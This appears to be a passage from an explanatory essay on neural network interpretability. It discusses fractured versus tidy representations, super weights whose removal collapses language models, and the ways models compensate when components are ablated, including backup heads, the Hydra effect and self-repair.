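One objection is that the trained network may be organized along directions that combine several neurons, as Saha and colleagues found with modules in recurrent networks. Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The new maps looked slightly more orderly, but nothing like the evolved network's. They also varied the weights along random directions, and the trained network's skull still lost its structure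 while the evolved network's changed in sensible ways.

The objection fails for symmetry because each neuron's map is a weighted sum of the maps for any alternative set of directions in its layer, and a sum of symmetric maps is symmetric. If changing the directions could make every map in a layer symmetric, the neurons' maps would have been symmetric already. The objection is stronger for separate features such as the mouth. A direction that controls only the mouth may exist, and both principal component analysis and a random search could miss it.

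### What the objective rewards

Like the loss for two weights whose product should be 4, *L* depends only on the output, so in that sense the second premise is true by definition. Whether something else in training favours tidiness is a harder question, and the evolved network's history gives a clue. Every picture a Picbreeder user saw came from a network with randomly changed weights. If a skull collapsed whenever a weight changed, users would have had no variants worth choosing. They were therefore unintentionally selecting for networks that respond well to weight changes, which is almost exactly what a weight sweep tests. Gradient descent applied no such selection. The two networks do differ, but the difference reflects what each process selected for more than an inherent defect in gradient descent.

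Kumar and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no users. NEAT reproduced the images, but its networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. A larger network is not necessarily a fractured one, but the result suggests that making a particular picture the objective has drawbacks even without gradients. It is still unknown whether humans have to make the choices. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models as the users, but it aimed to reproduce the conditions of the search, not the quality of the resulting networks.

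The evolved networks use unusual functions, such as sines and bell curves, which may also make symmetry easier to represent than it would be in a language model. These functions cannot explain the difference between the two skulls, because the trained network had them too. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks using only ReLU, a common function that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons in those networks showed skull shapes covered in fine noise, which cancelled out by the last layer. There is no evolved ReLU skull for comparison, so it is unclear how tidy a ReLU network could be.

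Later experiments have produced tidier networks with gradient descent. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained its other weights, some neurons became symmetric, though only with suitable settings. Their score peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed for each picture, and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose team includes two authors of the original skull comparison, changed the objective itself. They trained a second, small network to compress the first network's activations and reconstruct them, and added its reconstruction error to the loss:

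*L*_total = *L*_task + *λ* · *L*_reconstruction

The extra term rewards regular patterns because they are easier to compress, and *λ* sets how strongly. On the butterfly, adding the term produced more symmetric neurons and slightly reduced accuracy, although the result depended on the random starting weights. This result makes it less likely that tidy networks require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, as Kumar and colleagues had suggested they might.

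Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, it took a median of 98,000 steps to get 99 per cent of unseen problems right. The best version of their method needed 8,000. Another version needed 13,000 steps with a compressor that learned during training. It still needed only 33,000 with one that kept its random starting weights, so some of the benefit may come simply from restricting the activations.

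The transformer trained without their method is just as relevant to the hypothesis. It fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps, then gradually developed highly regular neurons over tens of thousands more. Training can therefore produce regular neurons even when the objective does not explicitly reward regularity, at least on a small task with one exact rule.

### From one picture to a language model

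Like the trained skull network, language models start from random weights, follow gradients towards a fixed objective, and learn everything in parallel. Kumar and colleagues think learning everything in parallel is harmful. A model trained on calculus before its arithmetic is reliable might develop special arithmetic for calculus problems and never merge it with its general arithmetic. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

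A language model's data are very different, however. The skull network trained on all 65,536 pixels of its picture and only had to reproduce those, so it lost nothing by learning each half separately. A language model has to handle sentences it has never seen, and a general rule helps it do that. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in a text, while nothing in the skull network links the left side of the picture to the right.

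Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might make a network represent symmetry once, but leave that experiment to others. In the nearest result, Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures. The network lacked the clean organisation that the same method had produced for single pictures. Three pictures may be too few to tell us much about the effect of training on thousands of skulls.

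Do and colleagues also argue that larger networks should be more fractured, because tidy solutions make up a smaller share of all solutions. For a task that needs *P* reusable parts and a network with *L* layers of *W* neurons, they put the share at no more than

*W*! / ((*W* − *P*)! · *W*^(*P*(*L* − 1)))

With two parts and three layers, the limit is 0.9 per cent for 10 neurons per layer and about 0.01 per cent for 100. With two layers, the formula approaches 1 as the network widens, so it does not support the claim for two-layer networks. Training also doesn't sample solutions at random, as Do and colleagues acknowledge, so it may usually produce a rare kind of solution.

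Kumar and colleagues' direct evidence about large models is mostly uneven behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in three out of three. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. The researchers infer that these models use separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. But a single mechanism with poor input would fail in the same way. GPT-4o might have one procedure for adding a thumb and be bad at drawing apes' hands.

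Correct answers are as inconclusive as wrong ones. GPT-4 adds up the animals correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have unified its arithmetic or merely covered more cases with fractured mechanisms. This follows reasonably from their first premise, and it means that no list of right answers could refute the hypothesis.

Evidence from inside the models is more useful, but it is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. They also cite a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. This network tracks the board partly through rules that apply to a few particular squares. On the other side, Sheppard and colleagues point to language models that represent counts, days of the week and colours in smooth, regular arrangements, and other researchers have found partly separate components for separate abilities.

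Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may explain the mixture, with a model forming tidy representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of sparsely covered topics. Nobody has yet tested this across the topics of a large model. If they are right, errors will be hardest to trace in subjects with little training data, where a model is also most likely to make them.

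## One weight whose removal stops a language model from writing

In the trained skull network, changing one weight usually distorts the picture. Llama-7B, an early language model from Meta, has almost seven billion weights, and setting a particular one of them to zero makes the model write gibberish. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) discovered this weight and called it a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. For comparison, they zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight.

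| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14 | 1,211 |

Guessing would score about 30 per cent on average, because most of the tests are multiple choice. On the one test where the model has to supply a missing word, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 per cent.

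### From one weight to every prediction

The super weight belongs to the MLP in the third layer. An MLP ends with a matrix of weights, the down projection, which turns its internal activations *x* into the numbers *y* that it adds to the residual stream:

*yⱼ* = Σ *Wⱼₖxₖ*, summed over all *k*

Suppose 10,000 of the inputs are about 0.1 and have weights of about 0.02, while one input is 400 and has a weight of 2. The small products add up to at most about 20, but the large one is 800. Yu and colleagues found this kind of coincidence in Llama-7B, where an unusually large input is multiplied by the super weight and produces one very large activation, the super activation. Setting the weight to zero reduced that activation by 75 per cent.

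Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the values get so large. In the closely related Llama 2 7B, the MLP multiplies two weighted sums of the same input *h*. For the affected outputs, the result is roughly

*λ* (*s* · *h*)²

where *s* is a particular direction and *λ* is a large constant. Doubling the input's component along *s* therefore quadruples the output. Almost any token at the start of a text lines up with *s*. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers treat it in the same way in every prompt. When Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position, 99.65 per cent of them produced the spike. They traced it to the MLP in the second layer, which is also where Yu and colleagues had located this model's super weight.

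The spike then passes through most of the network because skip connections make each layer add to the residual stream rather than replace it. Later layers add values hundreds or thousands of times smaller to that entry, until one or a few layers near the end cancel the spike by adding a similar value with the opposite sign. Until then, every layer rescales the stream by its overall size before using it. The spike accounts for most of that size, so rescaling shrinks the other entries and makes the first token almost the same in every prompt. Later layers can use it as a constant. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. These sinks persist when the super weight is removed, so something else must cause the collapse.

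Yu and colleagues also examined the model's next-word probabilities. Without the super weight, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent. They conclude that the super weight suppresses common function words. But a model that could no longer use its context would probably predict common words anyway, so the shift may be a symptom of the collapse rather than a separate function of the weight.

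To test how much of the damage came from losing the super activation, the researchers set the super weight to zero and restored the activation manually. Average accuracy rose from 35 to about 50 per cent, recovering roughly 42 per cent of the loss. That figure may be too high, because the restored scores on two of the seven tests surprisingly match the original model's to the second decimal place, while the recovery on the other five is only about 31 per cent. Perplexity stayed at 721. The super weight also multiplies an input for every other token in the text, and restoring one activation does not bring back those smaller contributions.

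### Finding the weight in one pass

Yu and colleagues can find a super weight with one run on one prompt, whereas zeroing each weight in turn would take billions of runs. They record the largest input and the largest output of the down projection in every layer. In Llama-7B, both spike in the same layer, at input 7003 and output 3968, so the super weight is the matrix entry that connects them. They then zero that weight and repeat the search until the very large activations are gone. Most of the models they examined have at most three super weights, and none has more than six.

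The result depends little on the prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 passages through the small model OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in every passage. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such activations appear abruptly in one layer instead of building up, which makes them easier to trace.

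An engineer can therefore point to this weakness as exactly as ImperialViolet pointed to Apple's duplicated line. Llama-7B is extremely fragile here, yet the weakness is easy to find, so being fragile and having faults that are hard to locate are separate properties.

Finding the weight is less useful for diagnosing ordinary mistakes. When Llama-7B gets a sum wrong, its super weight is intact, and the search that found the weight does not help explain the error. Removing the weight damages every ability that Yu and colleagues tested, so it is not a module for any one of them.

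The location is also specific to one training run. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of the language model Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed used for training. The three channels, or entries of the residual stream, with the largest activations in one version were all different from the top three in another. In the version the paper followed through training, the eventual top three already had the largest activations by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Later training changes the location much less. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after developers fine-tuned models to follow instructions.

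### Five models that collapse and five that do not

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on ten models. For five they used coordinates credited to Yu and colleagues, and for the other five they zeroed the two largest weights they could find.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Number zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Known coordinates | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
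| OLMo-7B | Known coordinates | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Known coordinates | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | Known coordinates | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | Known coordinates | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Size | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Size | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
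| Gemma-2-9B-it | Size | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

The first half of the table confirms the original finding and shows that multiple-choice accuracy can hide a model's collapse. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its score on a set of four-option science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. The test counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and a badly damaged model can still rank four options.

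Subramanian and colleagues take the second half as evidence that not every language model depends on super weights. That conclusion is too strong, because the two halves differ in the search method as well as in the models. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, by removing 7,000 large weights with little effect. The largest weights in the Qwen model are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing them did nothing. Subramanian and colleagues did not run the one-pass search for activation spikes on the five unaffected models, which is the obvious next step.

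*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one well-chosen bit in a Qwen, Llama or Gemma model pushes its accuracy below chance, even though the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer. But setting a weight to a harmful value is a different test from deleting it, and a model could fail one and pass the other.

### Neurons that fail only together

Some evidence also suggests that the models really do differ. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for small sets of neurons that a model cannot do without. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting from the top of the list, they zeroed one more neuron at a time until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. The number needed ranged from 3 to 45 across 21 models. Most of the neurons were outputs of down projections, the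 same kind of matrix that contains the super weights.

The models included Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, so three of the five apparently unaffected models, or close relatives of them, do have a critical set. In the smaller Llama model the set has four neurons, and Qin and colleagues tested every combination:

| Neurons removed from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Highest perplexity |
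|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.7 |
| Any three | 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

No single neuron in this set is indispensable, probably because the others compensate when one is removed. Llama-3.2-1B may therefore have no super weight and depend instead on several components that can substitute for one another. If so, the null result may reflect a real difference between models as well as the search method.

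The spiking channels in Pythia-410m behave similarly, though less dramatically. When McClendon and colleagues removed each of the top three channels separately partway through training, the share of attention going to the sink fell by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

Dependence on a group is much harder to find by ablation than dependence on one weight. A model with 16 layers and 2,048 outputs per MLP has 32,768 outputs to test one by one, but nearly 50 quadrillion sets of four. Removing only one or two members of the right set has almost no effect, so, as with Simon's safe when its dials do not click, there is little sign of a partly correct guess. Qin and colleagues avoided this search only because their ranking put the critical neurons near the top. The failure is about equally complete in Llama-7B and in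 this small Llama model, but testing components one at a time would reveal the cause only in Llama-7B.

### Training the important weights

If a few weights matter so much, fine-tuning only those might be efficient. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B, using the same four-option science questions, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights that they identified as super weights and froze the rest.

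| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Number of trained weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| "Super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59 |
| Random positions in down projections | 4,096 | 64.18 |
| All of each down projection, through LoRA | 1.31 million | 68.77 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common fine-tuning method. It keeps the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, so every entry of the sum changes in a coordinated way.

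Training the supposedly important weights reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix improved it. The result for random weights comes from a single run on one model, but a gap of 38 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the result is about super weights. Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B, and even the 1,000-passage test found only 58 positions in total, so a set of 4,096 must be almost entirely other weights, presumably just large ones. The paper is inconsistent about how the weights were selected, citing size in one place and activation spikes in another. It provides better evidence that training only a set of large weights can ruin a model.

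Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop caused the collapse. The derivative of the loss with respect to a down-projection weight is proportional to that weight's input, just as the derivative for *w*₂ was proportional to *w*₁ in the two-weight example. When the input is enormous, a small step in the weight changes the output a great deal, which also changes the next derivative. The trained weights moved by 8 per cent on average and by as much as 31 per cent. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it directly. They also used one learning rate throughout, so smaller steps might have prevented the collapse.

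### Repairing the damage by another route

A small repair experiment on OLMo-1B is more encouraging for local training. An independent researcher zeroed one super weight, which raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued "the ocean. The ocean." The researcher then froze the model and trained only a patch, a list of numbers added to the matrix row that had contained the zeroed weight. The patch learned to imitate the intact model's predictions.

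After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, and the model placed Tokyo in Japan. The patch had reversed about 93 per cent of the drop in the text's average log-probability.

The patch spread its changes over many entries of the row instead of simply putting the deleted number back, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model considerably worse. The patch was nearly three times as long as the original row and pointed in a very different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Since it writes to the same output as the deleted weight, it may have rebuilt the missing activation from other inputs. The researcher did not report measuring that activation, so the mechanism is uncertain.

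Even so, the experiment separates two of the meanings of location, because the damage comes from removing one weight and can be repaired by changing many others. An engineer who saw only the successful patch could not tell from it which weight had been deleted.

### Tolerance and extreme sensitivity in the same model

Large models can withstand many changes and still have a few hidden weak points. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped random bits in the stored weights of a small model, OPT-125M, at a rate of three in ten thousand. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2 per cent) and reached 6,442 in the worst. The experimenters then replayed the flips from some of the catastrophic trials individually and found single bits that could reproduce the collapse.

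*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) reports that removing one channel from LLaDA-8B reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 83 per cent to zero. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Removing the channel with the largest activations from Llama-3.1-8B, which has a very similar architecture, reduced its accuracy by only 4 points. But when the researchers compressed both models by storing each weight in 3 bits, LLaDA lost 1.8 points and Llama lost 64.7. Which model is more fragile therefore depends on the kind of change.

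The weak points can also be harder to locate than a spike in activation suggests. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, scored each internal MLP channel of Llama-3.1-8B by

½ · average of (*u* · *g*)²

where *u* is the channel's activation and *g* is the derivative of the loss with respect to it. A channel scores highly when it is strongly active at moments when the loss is sensitive to it. In the median layer, the top 1 per cent of channels accounted for 58.7 per cent of the total score. When the researchers removed half of all channels and made sure that this 1 per cent was among them, perplexity rose from 6.2 to over 800,000. Removing the same number of channels but sparing the top 1 per cent did far less damage.

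These critical channels overlapped little with those that had the largest activations. Which channels ranked as critical also depended on the text used for scoring. The top sets for different kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles and computer code, shared about 6 per cent of their combined members, so a list made from one kind of text could miss most of the channels that matter for another.

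Engineers can protect a weak point with little effort once they know where it is. Compression normally rounds all the numbers in a model, and one enormous value, such as the super activation, forces coarser rounding of the rest. Yu and colleagues set the super activation aside, rounded everything else and then restored it exactly. On Llama-7B, this achieved 75 to 82 per cent of the benefit of SmoothQuant, an established method that adjusts every channel.

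It may also be possible to train models without such large spikes. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard design, the largest activation reached 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding a second rescaling step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Another arrangement of the rescaling steps reduced it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. A good language model therefore doesn't need the spikes, which are a side effect of a common design. The experiments measured the size of the spikes but did not delete weights, so it is not known whether the redesigned models would keep working after losing any single weight. A model can also pass every test of single components and still depend on a small group of them, as with Qin and colleagues' four neurons.

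## Removing a component and seeing others make up for it

Qin and colleagues' four neurons are an example of redundancy, in which several components can each do the same job. Redundancy misleads an engineer who removes one component at a time. Suppose a network answers a question correctly as long as unit A or unit B is working. Removing either unit alone leaves the answer correct, because the other still works. An engineer who tested the units one by one would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would make the network get the answer wrong.

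### Dividing the credit

Game theory offers a fairer division, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains of cooperation. Switch off all the units, then switch them on one at a time. Each unit gets credit for the improvement that occurs when it comes on, and its Shapley share is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

share of *i* = average over all orders of [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

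Here *S* is the set of units already on when *i* joins, and *v* is the network's performance with only those units working. If A comes on first, the number of correct answers rises from 0 to 1, and B then adds nothing. In the other order, B adds 1 and A adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each unit's share is ½, and the shares add up to the one correct answer.

The network answers a second question correctly only if units C and D both work. Removing either one makes the answer wrong, so single ablations give each unit full credit, and the total credit is twice what the pair achieved. The Shapley calculation gives the credit to whichever unit is turned on second. Each unit is second in half of the orderings, so each again gets a share of ½.

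| Pair | Answers lost by removing one unit | Answers lost by removing both | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, where either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| C and D, where both are needed | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The shares are the same for both pairs, so they do not reveal which kind of pair an engineer is dealing with. The difference matters for finding faults. If C breaks, an answer goes wrong at once, but if A breaks, nobody notices until B breaks too. To tell the pairs apart, an engineer can calculate

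*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

which is −1 for A and B and +1 for C and D. This is the equivalent, for whole units, of the mixed second derivative for two weights.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires measuring the network's performance with every possible subset of units. A small language model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers can only sample them.

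### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found redundancy while studying how GPT-2 Small completes one kind of sentence. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". The researchers measured the difference between the two names' scores before the model converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name scored 3.56 higher on average, and it had the higher score in 99.3 per cent of them.

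Several groups of heads produce this result in sequence. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to steer the attention of three more heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

To remove a head, the researchers replaced its activation with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice. Removing all three name movers shrank the gap between the scores by only 5 per cent, though it should have ruined the answer. Other heads now raised the score of "Mary", and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

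The eight heads had behaved differently before the removal. Four had already acted much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had favoured "John". Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that training would produce exact duplicates, but heads that generally do different jobs can still overlap on one narrow kind of sentence.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor backups. Dropout may have contributed in GPT-2 Small, but compensation does not require it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

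Using prompts that asked for 1,209 facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they compared two measures of a layer's importance. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the score of the predicted token is, apart from a final rescaling, the sum of the layers' contributions. The direct effect of removing a layer is the loss of its own contribution while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the score when all the later layers recompute their outputs.

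For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may need. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

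Removing a layer can have a small total effect through two different mechanisms. Suppose the layer contributes *x* to a score and a later layer contributes *f*. In self-repair, *f* is zero while the first layer works and equals the missing contribution when the first layer is removed. In erasure, *f* is always −*x*, so the later layer cancels whatever the first one adds. In both cases, removing the first layer leaves the sum unchanged. McGrath and colleagues found partial versions of both. Late MLPs normally lowered the score of the model's preferred token, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

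When other components compensate for a removed one, whether to hold the removed component or the others responsible for the output depends on what an engineer wants to do. The direct effect is the better guide to how the intact model produced a particular answer. To predict what will happen if someone deletes the component, the total effect is more useful, since it includes any compensation. If an engineer deletes a layer that contributes to a wrong answer, later layers may supply the same answer, much as a model may have alternative paths for recalling a fact.

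A model in normal use never loses a layer, so it is unclear why training would produce this tolerance. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training steps may occasionally break a component, so that networks benefit from tolerating the loss.

### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used general text instead of selected prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined

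self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

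Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · score + (*S*/*S*′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head's contribution is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in size makes up for more than half of the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication because the percentages vary widely.

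Some of the remaining repair comes from individual neurons that erase less after the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of the removed head's contribution. The neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. An engineer therefore cannot expect one list of a head's backups to apply to every prompt.

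Rushing and Nanda also doubt that the backup name movers are a separate kind of component. These heads also move names on general text. The pair suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. Consistent with this idea, some heads contribute less when the researchers add a head's own output to its input. Other heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, seem to have no backup.

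### Compensation measured as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes one. It argues that the components that appear to compensate were already opposing the signal before it was removed.

Researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that account for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict.

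Instead of simply deleting the core neurons, they varied the strength of the signal. If a core neuron's activation is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, they set it to

(*a* + *a*′)/2 + *λ* · (*a* − *a*′)/2

where *λ* is the dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement the formula becomes 4 + 2*λ*. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal 6, a dose of 0 gives the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 gives the false statement's value.

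An ordinary ablation is also a dose, but one the experimenter does not choose, and it can damage one answer while reinforcing another. In the example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the value for a false one. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which makes the correct signal stronger than normal.

At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution *E* of many later components. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin in favour of the right verdict fell. A positive *E* means that the component supports the verdict and a negative *E* means that it opposes it. The measurements approximately followed a straight line:

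*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

The first term is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and *γ* measures how sensitive the component is to the core's signal. If *γ* is positive, the component is a relay, which passes the signal on. If *γ* is negative, it is a counterweight, whose contribution falls as the core's signal grows.

One late neuron in the Qwen model has an own contribution of −1.79 and a *γ* of −1.16. The line puts its contribution at −2.95 in the normal model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 when the signal is reversed. The measured values at the two ends were about −2.87 and −0.51. An experimenter who moved the core to the midpoint would see this neuron's contribution rise by 1.16 and might call that repair. But the contribution counted against the right verdict at all three doses, and only became less negative as the core's support for that verdict fell.

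### How far the dose law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. To test whether each direction's response to the core was linear, they fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was about 9 per cent of a direction's range. A slightly curved line predicted the same points better, so the law is a good approximation but not exact. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law fails.

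They then applied the method to GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Mary and John, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that these two could influence followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of the seven were among Wang and colleagues' backup heads. One head's slope, −0.89, was seven times as steep as any other, and earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third followed a curve, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the head with the steepest slope.

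The gradual responses are evidence against a backup that stays idle until damage passes some threshold. They are weaker evidence that all compensation is the release of opposition. Consider a component with an own contribution of 0.2 and a *γ* of −0.2. It contributes nothing in the normal model and 0.2 when the core is at its midpoint, as a proportional backup would. Under the law, it is a counterweight whose two contributions normally cancel, but the measurements fit either description. Release of opposition is the most convincing explanation for components like the Qwen neuron, which clearly oppose the right answer before any intervention.

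The law may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Replacing an activation with an average changes it by a different amount on each prompt, so compensation would vary between prompts even if every slope were fixed. In GPT-2 Small, this kind of ablation pushed one name mover outside its natural range on 40 per cent of sentence pairs and another on only 8 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues have not tested the explanation on general text. Their main evidence comes from one true/false task with a one-word answer. They also chose the components by searching their weights for directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general.

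If the law holds more widely, engineers could look for likely compensators before removing anything. In each of the four models, components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. Engineers would still need an experiment to tell whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, because they can't determine this from the weights.

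### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

Redundancy can also occur within a single layer. As *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows, a model may therefore need information even if accuracy drops only slightly when researchers delete the direction that a probe uses to read it. Researchers often conclude from such a drop that the model does not need the information. Suppose a layer stores the same value *y* in two places, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first. Deleting the first leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second.

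Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. In one network, a probe read this from the last layer with 98.7 per cent accuracy. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe scored 98.8 per cent. The deletion had not removed the information, so its effect on the model, whether large or small, could not show whether the model needed that information. The same doubt applies to the result in *Decodability is Not Causality*, which reported a change on 18 per cent of statements after removing one direction.

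A better test is to delete one probe direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance or the experimenter reaches a limit. Deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent on the odd-or-even task and on another that tracks rearrangements of three objects. Repeated deletion removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4 per cent.

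The comparison with random directions is essential because removing enough of any layer will damage a network. When Jiang deleted 100 of 128 directions from a transformer that tracks nested brackets, the model lost 93 per cent of its accuracy above chance, but it also lost 59 per cent when the 100 directions were random. With 32 directions, the losses were 83 per cent and 4 per cent for random ones, which is much clearer evidence that the model uses the information in the deleted directions.

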